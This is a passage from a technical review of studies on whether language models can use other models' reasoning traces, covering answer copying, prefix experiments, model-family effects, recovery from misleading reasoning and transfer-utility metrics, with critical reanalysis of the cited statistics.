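Pairs that included the trace's writer agreed more often than pairs of outside readers. Arithmetic alone could produce this gap, so it is not necessarily a sign of writer-specific content. Suppose the writer always repeats its own answer and each outside reader independently reaches that answer 80% of the time. The writer and a reader then agree 80% of the time, but two outside readers both reach the writer's answer only 64% of the time.

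### What each reader gained

The MedCalc accuracies are more informative. Each column below is a reader, and bold marks a model that reads its own trace.

| Trace from | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron | **0.14** | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OpenThinker | 0.21 | **0.24** | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
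| GPT-OSS | 0.26 | 0.44 | **0.43** | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| QwQ | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | **0.38** | 0.37 |
| DAPO | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | **0.41** |

Four of the five readers did better with some other model's trace than with their own. GPT-OSS was the exception, but it scored slightly higher with no trace than with its own.

That count overstates the result. With 100 problems, a score of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.05 (the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100). The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.07 if we treat them as independent. Nemotron's rise from 0.14 to 0.34 and OpenThinker's from 0.24 to 0.44 are about three standard errors each, so they are very probably real. The clear gains all came when a weak model read a strong model's reasoning. QwQ's improvement of 0.02 and DAPO's of 0.03 could easily be chance, as could GPT-OSS's higher score with its own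 trace.

Copying explains part of these gains. Nemotron scored between 0.38 and 0.41 with the three strong models' traces when they included the stated answers. With those answers deleted, it scored between 0.26 and 0.34, still about twice its score with its own trace.

Weak traces lowered readers' scores as much as strong traces raised them. Nemotron's traces cut GPT-OSS's score from 0.43 to 0.24, although GPT-OSS could have scored 0.45 by ignoring them. OpenThinker's traces brought all five readers to between 0.21 and 0.26, close to OpenThinker's own 0.24, regardless of their original scores. The readers mostly followed the reasoning they received, whether it was good or bad.

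To test for writer-specific content, we need to separate it from the writer's general quality and the reader's general ability. Let S(r, w) be reader r's score with writer w's trace. For two models A and B, the own-trace advantage is

[S(A, A) − S(B, A)] − [S(A, B) − S(B, B)]

If A is just a better reader than B, it leads by the same amount on both traces and the lead cancels. A positive result means each model does better with its own trace than its ability and the trace's quality would predict. For GPT-OSS and DAPO, which have similar scores and come from different families, the result is (0.43 − 0.44) − (0.39 − 0.41) = 0.01. For GPT-OSS and QwQ it is 0.02. Neither result shows a private advantage, but the standard error is about 0.10, so a moderate one could go unnoticed.

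The benchmark is also poorly suited to finding one. Compared with an empty trace, the three strong models' own traces changed their scores by −0.02, +0.02 and +0.03. The traces barely helped the models that wrote them, so there was little benefit for another model to miss out on. This is possibly because a model given an empty trace can still work through the problem in the text of its answer, the same problem with baselines discussed in the first section.

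Instruction induction adds little, because the scores hardly vary: the readers averaged 0.55 with no trace and between 0.57 and 0.61 with one.

### Swapping among sizes of one model

Khalafyan (2025), in *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?*, held the family fixed and varied only the size. Five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each wrote traces for 448 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level difficulty. Each model then answered from every model's traces by giving only the letter of its choice. The scores are percentages:

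| Writer | 0.6B reader | 1.7B reader | 4B reader | 8B reader | 14B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | **14.1** | 16.5 | 19.6 | 19.9 | 20.5 |
| 1.7B | 22.1 | **27.2** | 29.5 | 32.4 | 33.7 |
| 4B | 34.2 | 34.6 | **40.8** | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| 8B | 42.2 | 43.1 | 44.0 | **46.7** | 51.8 |
| 14B | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.6 | 58.7 | **59.2** |

The writer's size matters far more than the reader's. Moving from the smallest writer to the largest adds 36 to 40 points, compared with 5 to 12 points from the smallest reader to the largest.

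This grid also gives a cleaner test of whether a model's trace helps that model more than it helps others. Qwen3 models averaged 37.6% when reading their own traces and 37.5% when reading another size's, so having written the trace gave them almost no advantage on average. Every writer and every reader counts equally in both averages, so differences in trace quality and reader ability cancel, as they do in the formula above.

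However, copying could produce the same pattern. Khalafyan passed on complete traces and doesn't report removing the answers. If the 14B model's trace ends by naming option C, the 0.6B model can repeat the letter and score nearly as well as the 14B model without following any of the science. Such a test would not detect an idea that only the 14B model could use.

With the 0.6B model's traces, all five readers scored below the 25% that guessing would give. Those traces averaged more than 14,500 tokens, three times as long as the 14B model's, and some may have hit the 32,768-token limit before reaching a conclusion. Readers may then have failed to give a valid letter. Khalafyan puts the uncertainty of each score at about 0.06 percentage points, but that can't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 448 questions, the standard error is about 2 points for most of these scores,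 so the 5-point gap between the smallest and largest readers of the 14B traces is uncertain.

### When the writers are right

In both experiments, a better writer helped mainly because its traces led to the right answer more often. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) control for this difference in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*. They gave traces from four writers to seven readers, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of science and commonsense questions. To measure how much a trace helps, they counted how many of a reader's own mistakes it corrected, using only questions that all four writers had answered correctly.

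With that restriction, the share of mistakes corrected depends mostly on the reader. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it ranged from 49% for Falcon3-10B to 99% for Phi4-14B and Llama3.1-70B, while the averages for the four writers differed by only 6 points. Readers ranked similarly whichever model had written the trace, but the ranking of writers varied widely from reader to reader. Results for the same reader could also vary by task. Llama3.1-70B corrected 99% of its mistakes on GSM8K but 45% on the science questions. If Falcon3-10B gets little from correct traces by all four writers, the cause is more likely Falcon3-10B itself than a private language in each writer.

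Aggarwal and colleagues also report how often a reader reached the writer's answer, right or wrong. Falcon3-10B did so on 97% of all 1,319 GSM8K questions, which leaves about 40 mismatches. But if it corrected only 49% of its mistakes, it was still wrong on about 350 questions that every writer had answered correctly. Both figures can hold only if the two tests gave the reader different inputs, and the paper describes no such difference. For example, the traces may have included the stated answer in the first test but not in the second. If so, the 97% mostly measures copying, and the 49% is closer to the value of the reasoning.

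The readers' starting scores are also suspiciously low. Gemma3-12B on its own got 50 of 757 four-option science questions right, or 7%, when guessing would give 25%. It could probably have answered more of them correctly but failed to use the required format. If so, a trace that helped only by showing the format would still count as having corrected the model's reasoning.

### Do related models read each other better?

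None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model family. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, although it used prefixes instead of complete traces. A larger Gemma model and a larger Llama model each began solving 5,000 competition mathematics problems. A smaller Gemma and a smaller Llama then each finished both sets of solutions. Lu and colleagues conclude that belonging to the same family is decisive.

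That conclusion weakens once we subtract what each reader scores on its own, which is 36.3% for the small Gemma and 47.8% for the small Llama. The table gives the gain in percentage points. The researchers placed the cuts by the running total of the writer's log-probabilities, so "25%" doesn't mean a quarter of the tokens.

| Prefix | Gemma reads Gemma | Llama reads Gemma | Gemma reads Llama | Llama reads Llama |
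|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +5.5 | −4.2 | −0.1 | −5.6 |
| 50% | +13.6 | +5.5 | +2.2 | −1.5 |
| 75% | +19.0 | +16.0 | +5.7 | +2.3 |

The small Gemma gained more than the small Llama from both the Gemma and Llama writers. It started lower and had more room to improve. Both readers gained much more from Gemma's prefixes than from Llama's, so the small Llama benefited more from reasoning written outside its own model family.

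Applying the own-trace formula to model families instead of single models gives an own-family advantage of 4.2 points at the first cut, 4.4 at the second and −0.5 at the third. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the first two advantages are probably real. But the effect is small, and it disappears at the third cut, when the reader gets most of the trace. It may reflect difficulty continuing an unfamiliar style more than difficulty understanding the ideas.

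*CoT-X* (2025) makes the broader claim that transfer was consistently stronger within a model family than between families. It covers all 64 pairings among four DeepSeek-R1 models and four Qwen3 models on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Most traces were far too long for the intended use, so the researchers shortened them to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, either by cutting them off or by having Qwen3-32B summarize them. They also report that DeepSeek's traces worked better for Qwen readers than Qwen's traces did for DeepSeek readers. Both patterns appeared again with Chinese and English translations of the questions.

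The difference in the readers' abilities could explain the asymmetry by itself. Qwen3-8B, answering from its own reasoning, beat DeepSeek-R1-7B by more than 40 points. DeepSeek-R1-7B got 23.2% of the Japanese questions right, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Qwen readers should therefore score higher than DeepSeek readers on almost any text. The summaries may have added to the asymmetry, since a Qwen model wrote them and could have put DeepSeek's reasoning into a style familiar to Qwen readers.

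The advantage within families is harder to explain this way. Taken literally, it means that DeepSeek's traces worked better for DeepSeek's weak readers than for Qwen's strong ones, which would be a remarkable sign of compatibility. But *CoT-X* reports these results only in colored grids and verbal descriptions, without a number for any of the four combinations of families, so the advantage can't be calculated from the paper. *CoT-X* also makes an arithmetic error elsewhere, claiming that testing only 15 of the 64 pairings saves 84% of the work, when it saves 77%.

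The two families are also related. DeepSeek's reasoning models at these four sizes are older Qwen models trained further on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so any difference between them and Qwen3 would have to come from that further training or from differences between Qwen generations.

### Predicting a model's answers

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives the most precise figures for a model-specific effect, using a different kind of experiment. Hong and Roth asked GPT-5-mini to predict how another model would answer a question about a passage of text. GPT-5-mini saw that model's answer to an earlier question about the same passage, either with or without a chain of thought. Llama's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting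 those of Mistral and Qwen.

The 5.8-point gap compares different target models, though. Mistral and Qwen gained less from their own chains of thought (18.4 and 22.3 points, or 20.3 on average) than Llama did from its own. The fair comparison is between the gains Mistral and Qwen got from Llama's text and from their own, which differ by only about 2 points.

Much of the remaining gain may come from facts quoted from the passage rather than from how any model reasons. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini contain the questions, the earlier answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A chain of thought that quotes the passage therefore gives GPT-5-mini facts it otherwise lacks, and any model's chain of thought can do that. This fits the large gains across models, which Hong and Roth also attribute mainly to information about the task.

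Even a large gap would answer a different question from the one that trace swaps address. When a reader solves a problem, the gain is the rise in its chance of giving the correct answer. When it predicts the writer, it sees the writer's answer y to question x and has to guess the writer's answer y′ to a related question x′. The gain becomes

P_r(y′ | x′, x, y, z) − P_r(y′ | x′, x, y)

The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula, so if the writer is going to get x′ wrong, a good predictor has to give the same wrong answer.

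Suppose two models judge that a patient has no heart disease. The first model's explanation is that the patient is young, and the second's is that exercise causes no chest pain. Either explanation could help a reader reach the same diagnosis. But to predict what the first model will conclude about an older patient with the same symptoms, a reader needs to know that it relies on age.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical diagnoses and moral dilemmas. Five predictor models, some of them also among the 18, predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair. Seeing the model's explanation of its first answer corrected 11% to 37% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Explanations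 from other models that had given the same first answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. So a model's explanations contain information about that model that other models can't easily supply.

This information is about the model that wrote it, but other models can understand it. Several of the 18 models were versions of Claude, and Claude's explanations helped the five predictors predict Claude's answers, even though none of the predictors was a version of Claude.

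## Partial reasoning: copied answers and usable steps

A reader that answers correctly after reading another model's complete trace may have followed the reasoning or copied the last line. Pal and colleagues deleted the sentences that stated the answer, but the remaining text can still reveal it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports a check on 150 problems whose answers are arithmetic expressions. On all of them, a model's successful reasoning made the answer predictable even without the final expression.

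Researchers also separate copying from help by cutting the trace into prefixes. They give a reader the first tenth of a trace, then the first two tenths, and so on. They note where the reader first gets the answer right and where the answer first appears in the text, which they call answer leakage. If the two points coincide, the reader probably copied the answer, but a reader that succeeds earlier can't have copied a stated answer. Transfer utility, covered in the next section, and a method of choosing training data discussed later also use prefixes.

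### Ten prefixes and two ways to answer

Cheng and colleagues took traces from three writers: Qwen3-4B, its "Thinking" version, and GPT-OSS-20B. They used four weaker readers: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested all 12 pairs on three kinds of problem. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro consists of ten-option questions that depend heavily on knowledge. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what they own, and a solution counts only if every cell of the grid is right.

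A program split each trace at sentence ends into ten parts of roughly equal length. It then placed a prefix of the trace (the first part, the first two parts and so on) inside the reader's own thinking. In one mode, it closed the thinking right after the prefix and added a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:", so the reader had to answer at once. In the other, it left the thinking open, and the reader could continue reasoning before it got the same cue. Each reader made five attempts per prefix, and its most common answer counted.

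| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between reader and writer with the complete trace (points) | 0.17 | 0.46 | 3.63 |
| First success before the answer appears, answering at once | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| First success before the answer appears, continuing to reason | 88.11% | not reported | 77.1% |

With their own reasoning, the readers solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems and the writers solved 70% to 84%. Complete traces closed nearly the whole gap, but the first row doesn't separate using the reasoning from copying the answer. Some of the larger gap on ZebraLogic comes from answers in the wrong format. The other two rows show how much depends on copying, in runs where the writer was right and the reader was right at least once.

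On AIME, when readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the answer appeared. The four readers' scores also rose almost together, although Qwen3-1.7B is about three times as accurate as Qwen3-0.6B on its own. If the readers had been using the unfinished reasoning, the better ones should have scored clearly higher. The close match between readers from different families is therefore weak evidence about writer-specific content, since any model can copy a number.

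Cheng and colleagues examine one AIME problem in both modes. The writer first states the correct answer 70% of the way through its trace. Readers that had to answer immediately were wrong until that point, when several switched to the correct answer together. When readers could continue reasoning, several reached the answer earlier, each at a different point in the trace. They needed to continue reasoning because the remaining work was too much to do without writing it down.

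### How much the early successes prove

The 88% figure doesn't exclude problems that the reader could have solved without help, and the reader also gets several tries at each problem. Suppose a reader gets a problem right 30% of the time and the prefixes don't help at all. With any one prefix, it has about a 16% chance of getting at least three of its five answers right. If it gets six prefixes before the answer appears, it has about a 66% chance of reaching that threshold with at least one of them.

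Two other facts make it likely that the partial reasoning helped readers do more than copy the answer. Average accuracy generally rose as the prefixes grew, and repeated tries can't explain that, because each prefix length has its own score. Errors in detecting leaks on AIME also tend to overstate copying and understate early help. The program looked for the correct number anywhere in the trace, so if the answer is 25 and the writer happens to use 25 in an intermediate step, the program records a leak too early.

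Cheng and colleagues then looked only at the 494 cases where a reader failed without a prefix but succeeded with one that didn't contain the answer. Another model classified 235 of the prefixes as mainly supplying an approach, 234 as supplying concrete intermediate results, and 25 as unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is only approximate.

One of the approach prefixes, written by GPT-OSS-20B, concerns a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens. It gives the rule that a position is lost if every move from it leads to a position the opponent can win, and a plan to work through small cases. That is enough for a reader that can continue the reasoning, since the losing positions soon form a pattern (2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on). A reader that has to answer immediately must find the pattern and count the positions without writing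 out any steps.

A prefix with intermediate results does more of the work. In another problem, three numbers a, b and c add up to 300, and the writer has already derived

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

From here, one factoring step gives (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers is 100. Neither the game's recurrence nor this equation uses notation specific to the model that wrote it. The Llama reader, which has a different base model from GPT-OSS-20B, failed both problems without a prefix and solved them with one.

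### Why the type of task matters

On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the 64.4% of first successes that came before the answer appeared probably owe more to the readers' knowledge than to the prefixes. Readers' scores already differed with no prefix and mostly stayed in the same order until near the end of the trace. A reader with some knowledge of chemistry, for example, can choose the right option before the writer does.

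ZebraLogic answers have many parts, and readers can use some of them before the complete solution appears. When readers first succeeded, the writer had already stated an average of 82.8% of the correct cells if they had to answer at once, and 37.7% if they could continue the reasoning. In a 20-cell grid, that's roughly 17 cells versus 7 or 8. Filling the last three cells may take only a little elimination, while filling 12 takes substantial reasoning from the clues. A test that checks only whether the writer has stated the complete answer would count both as success without leakage.

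The last part of a trace can also make it seem that the reader hardly matters. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) swapped trace prefixes among seven reasoning models and made the models answer immediately. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the choice of trace accounted for 65.2% of the variation in accuracy with nine tenths of the reasoning and 99.5% with all of it. The researchers suggest that the explicit conclusion at the end of most traces causes the jump, though they didn't remove the conclusions to check.

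Copying also limits how much reasoning can be saved by stopping the writer early. Cheng and colleagues tried stopping the writer as soon as several readers agreed on an answer from a prefix of its reasoning. With four readers on AIME problems, only 66.89% of first agreements came after the answer had appeared, and many of the earlier ones were unstable. Requiring the same answer on two prefixes in a row raised that share to 91.67% and preserved the writer's accuracy. But the writer still had to produce 82% of its reasoning, because the readers mostly agreed only after the answer had appeared.

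### Finishing another family's solution

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu and colleagues used the more informative of these two modes, letting readers continue the reasoning. As the previous section showed, the accuracy scores gave an own-family advantage of about 4 points at the first two cuts and none at the third. Lu and colleagues also scored the combined solutions from 0 to 1 with a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. Applying the same formula to these ratings gives an own-family advantage of 0.033 at the first cut, 0.014 at the second and 0.007 at the third.

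The ratings therefore support a small early advantage for related models. Some of the decline in that advantage is automatic, because two solutions that share a longer prefix have fewer steps in which to differ. In the accuracy results, answer leakage may also have contributed to the decline. The cuts are based on the writer's running total of log-probabilities, and predictable text adds almost nothing to that total, so a cut at 75% can leave less than a quarter of the text unwritten. Lu and colleagues don't report how many prefixes already contained the answer. The small Llama scored 63.8% with Gemma's longest prefixes, only 4.3 points below the larger Gemma's own score, so many of those prefixes may have contained nearly the whole solution.

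Lu and colleagues also presented the text to readers differently from Cheng and colleagues. They put the prefix after the question in the user's message and asked the model to solve the problem step by step. A reader could treat the prefix as a hint and start again. A model is more likely to continue from the same text when it appears inside the model's own thinking, whether the text helps or hurts.

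### Recovering from a misleading prefix

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested what happens when that text is misleading, using 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model began a problem it could solve. Partway through its reasoning, a program inserted the words "Wait. Let me think" and the first 20% of the same model's reasoning about an unrelated question. The model then had to return to the original problem and finish it.

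On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in all eight attempts, the average recovery rate was 74.9%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks didn't predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average benchmark score, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Interruptions at the very beginning were the hardest to recover from. R1-Qwen-32B, a DeepSeek model, recovered from 21.0% of them, compared with 88.5% of interruptions that came 80% of the way through. Keeping the model's opening paragraph, which usually restates the problem, raised recovery from the earliest interruptions to 74.5%. The restatement added no information, since the question was already in the prompt, but it probably gave the model something in its own reasoning to return to.

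These failures don't depend on which model wrote the distraction. When Li and Goyal repeated the test with distractions from five other models, the average recovery rate was 74.4%, almost the same as before. The test provides little evidence of how well a model understands another model's work on the same problem, because the inserted text is about an entirely different subject.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, come closer by including wrong solutions to the same problem. They took these from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and placed them in the thinking of DeepSeek models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models' accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a great deal, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problems from scratch. Because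 the wrong solutions were complete, the models may also have lost some accuracy by copying the wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also asked the models to judge inserted reasoning instead of continuing it. Most models could tell when a passage addressed a different question, but when the same passage appeared in their own thinking, they tended to follow it instead of applying that judgment. They were much worse at recognizing a wrong solution to the right question, which often requires solving the problem again.

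### Building on a stronger model's prefix

Li and Goyal's second test gives each reader model part of a correct chain of reasoning for problems that it had solved in at most one of eight attempts. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B supplied the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their reasoning, and the reader continued from there. The five strongest of the 15 models had too few unsolved mathematics problems to take part.

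On problems that were hard for all ten remaining readers, none scored above 9.2%. On problems that were hard for each individual reader, scores ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%, but many prefixes already contained the answer. The table averages the results for the ten readers.

| Share of the stronger model's trace | Reader correct | Answer already in the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 22.6% | 12.5% |
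| 60% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| 80% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement with longer prefixes matches the increase in the number of prefixes that state the answer. The remaining 5.6 to 10.1 points could be close to what the readers would have solved without help, since the selection allowed one success in eight attempts. Fresh attempts without a prefix would have settled this, but Li and Goyal don't report any.

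Subtracting the leaked answers can also hide real help, because readers didn't always accept an answer they received. Given 80% of the trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of the problems, although 46.2% of the prefixes contained the answer, so it must sometimes have read a correct answer, kept reasoning, and failed to give it. Cheng and colleagues' readers couldn't do this when they had to answer at once.

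The results on coding problems are more encouraging than Li and Goyal's conclusion that models can't genuinely continue the reasoning. Li and Goyal compared each reader's score when it continued from the prefix with its score when it had to answer immediately. Continuing made almost no difference on average for three of the seven readers, but the other four gained between 7 and 14 points. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for instance, rose from 35.1% to 49.4%. With the longest prefixes, answering immediately was better only for the same three readers, not for "most models" as Li and Goyal write.

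Problem selection explains much of the difference between these low scores and Cheng and colleagues' finding that AIME readers usually succeed before the answer appears. Cheng and colleagues included problems within the readers' reach and counted the first of several successes. Li and Goyal kept only problems that the readers almost never solved and averaged over all prefixes. A few good steps can help a reader finish a problem it can almost solve, but may not be enough when every remaining step is also too hard.

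### Does solo training produce poor readers?

The evidence suggests that models struggle to use others' attempts more because of limited ability and poor judgment about what to follow than because the writing is unfamiliar. Still, training a model only on its own attempts could leave it unable to use others', even clear ones.

Li and Goyal gave the same kind of prefixes to readers on problems the readers could already solve every time. Accuracy stayed between 98.1% and 99.7%, so another model's text didn't disrupt them. But they may not have used it, since a reader that ignored the prefix and started over would have scored just as well.

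Familiarity with the stronger model's style didn't help much on the hard problems either. Qwen3-1.7B learned from larger Qwen3 models, but it scored 25.6% with Qwen3-235B's prefixes and 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1's. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from QwQ-32B's traces, scored 30.6% with QwQ-32B's prefixes and 35.7% with DeepSeek-R1's. These results give no sign that readers depend on the style they learned from. They also don't show that DeepSeek-R1 writes more clearly, because the problem sets for the three stronger models overlapped only partly.

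A small experiment, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, did find that a wrong argument swayed a related reader more than an unrelated one. It used 36 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had led a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters to argue for a wrong answer. Two small models then read the argument without the hint. With the complete trace, the related DeepSeek reader chose the wrong answer 93% of the time, up from 29%, and Qwen3-1.7B chose it 77% of the time, up from 31%.

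Qwen3-1.7B's initial leaning explains its answers better than any difficulty following the text. On seven questions where it already leaned toward the right answer, it mostly didn't follow the wrong argument, but it followed a correct trace from the same writer 98% of the time. On six questions where it leaned the other way, it followed the wrong argument and accepted the correct trace only 23% of the time. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated how readily the related reader complied, because the experiment used only questions on which the larger DeepSeek model had been easy to sway.

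Training a model to improve its own accuracy can also make it better at using other models' reasoning. Li and Goyal trained two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on AM-Thinking-32B's correct traces. These models recovered from distractions less often than those trained on traces from QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although they did about as well on the benchmark. Li and Goyal then trained them further with GRPO, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, and use of a stronger model's prefixes improved by 8.3% to 8.7%. The second gain is only slightly larger than the 5.4% to 7.6% improvement on the benchmark, so the models may simply have become better at mathematics. Still, one wouldn't expect these results if reinforcement learning on solo attempts made models worse readers. Li and Goyal suggest that GRPO helps because a model encounters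 its own failed reasoning during training and is rewarded for recovering from it.

Developers can also include other models' reasoning in this training. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, gave a model the first 40% to 80% of a correct trace and rewarded it for finishing the problem, without training it to imitate the prefix. In five problems they examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, such as the choice of a lemma, and then jumped.

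They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on prefixes from Qwen3-4B and, separately, on prefixes from Llama itself. Both worked about equally well, even when the trained model later had to solve problems without a prefix. Some prefixes may have contained the answer, but copying it wouldn't have taught the model to solve problems on its own, so the model could learn from Qwen's partial reasoning about as well as from its own.

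## Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

If training on a model's own accuracy favors reasoning that helps only that model, the most accurate models should be among the hardest for weaker models to follow. Roytburg and colleagues looked for this pattern in 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. They conclude that traces from the most accurate and most concise models help weaker models least. Their data support this for one model family, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but only weakly for accurate models in general.

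### Two measures of transfer

The 12 models that wrote the traces attempted 5,000 competition problems from MATH, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,598 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, read the traces. Without the traces, these readers solved about 21% of the MATH problems and did little better than guessing on the other two sets.

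The method, like the experiments in the previous section, uses prefixes. A program gives the reader the first three sentences of a correct trace, then the first six, and so on. The reader continues each prefix for up to 1,024 tokens. If it still hasn't given a usable answer, the program adds "The answer is" and lets it finish. Llama needed this cue in about 98% of its attempts on GPQA and the LSAT, so its scores there depend heavily on answers given after the cue.

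The results go into 50 bins according to how much of the trace the reader has seen: up to 2%, up to 4%, and so on. If μ(x) is the weak models' average accuracy after x% of the trace, then

first-order transfer utility = average of μ(x) over all bins

This is high if weak readers start to succeed early and keep succeeding. The second-order measure shows how evenly their first successes spread over the trace. Let h(x) be the share of first successes that fall in bin x. Then

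second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log(number of bins)

This is the entropy of the first successes, scaled so that 100% means a perfectly even spread and 0% means they all fall in one bin.

Here is a small example with five bins instead of 50, assuming that a reader that can solve a problem with one prefix also solves it with every longer prefix.

| Writer | 20% seen | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | First-order | Second-order |
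|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 36% | 31% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three writers look the same when the reader sees their complete traces. Writer A gives the reader something useful in every part of the trace, so a fifth of the first successes fall in each bin. Writer B holds back the decisive step until the end. Writer C states the answer in its first sentence, so it gets a perfect first-order score. The second-order measure is meant to detect such cases.

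### The 12 writers

The table averages each score over the three tasks, with the most accurate writer first.

| Writer | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 43.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2,141 | 43.6% | 76.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 61.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 56.9% | 68.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 3,099 | 43.3% | 74.5% |
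| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 47.8% | 68.4% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 41.8% | 85.6% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 60.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 48.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 696 | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 52.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 45.1% | 89.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks first in accuracy but 11th in first-order transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B, a much less accurate model from Nvidia, ranks second in transfer utility. The ranks exaggerate some differences. GPT-OSS-120B is only about two points behind Gemma-3-12B, which ranks seventh. The large gap is between four writers with long traces (Kimi-K2, OpenReasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ) and the other writers. Even GPT-OSS-120B's traces probably helped, since the weak readers averaged 34.7% on MATH over its prefixes, compared with about 21% on their own.

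The second-order scores mostly track trace length, with a correlation of −0.91, and the sampling method may explain why. A reader gets one attempt for every three sentences, so it has made three attempts by the 3% mark of a 300-sentence trace but makes its first at the 10% mark of a 30-sentence trace. Because a lucky guess counts as a success, long traces will tend to have more first successes in the earliest bins, even if their useful content is evenly spread.

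Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary can drop or add steps, so its score would be a poor measure of the original trace. The "most accurate models" are therefore the most accurate of the 12 studied, not of all models.

### Are the most accurate models the hardest to follow?

Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. It pools 36 results, one for each writer on each task, so it mixes differences between writers with differences between tasks. The writers averaged 83% on MATH and 50% on GPQA, while the weak readers' scores rose from 45% on MATH to 55% on GPQA, where four answer options make guessing easier. This difference between the tasks would produce a negative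 correlation even if accurate writers were just as easy to follow as inaccurate ones.

The correlation is much weaker within each task (−0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT). Ranking the 12 writers by the averages in the table gives −0.17. With 12 models, the standard error is about 0.3, so this could easily be chance. The paper's confidence interval for the pooled figure is narrow (−0.42 to −0.36), but it comes from resampling traces, so it reflects how precisely these 12 models were measured and doesn't account for how the result might change with a different 12.

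The negative correlation between accuracy and transfer comes from the two GPT-OSS models, which are unusually terse. Without them, the correlation for the remaining ten models is +0.27. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, rank third and fourth in accuracy, and first and third in transfer.

The accuracy figures may be biased against writers with long traces. Each writer had at most 8,192 tokens for its reasoning and answer, and a writer that ran out before answering would have failed the problem. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA, close to the limit, and scored only 29%. QwQ-32B scored 40% on MATH, far below R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 79%. When Li and Goyal gave QwQ and R1-Distill up to 32,000 tokens on five mathematics benchmarks, QwQ scored higher, 80.5% to 72.3%.

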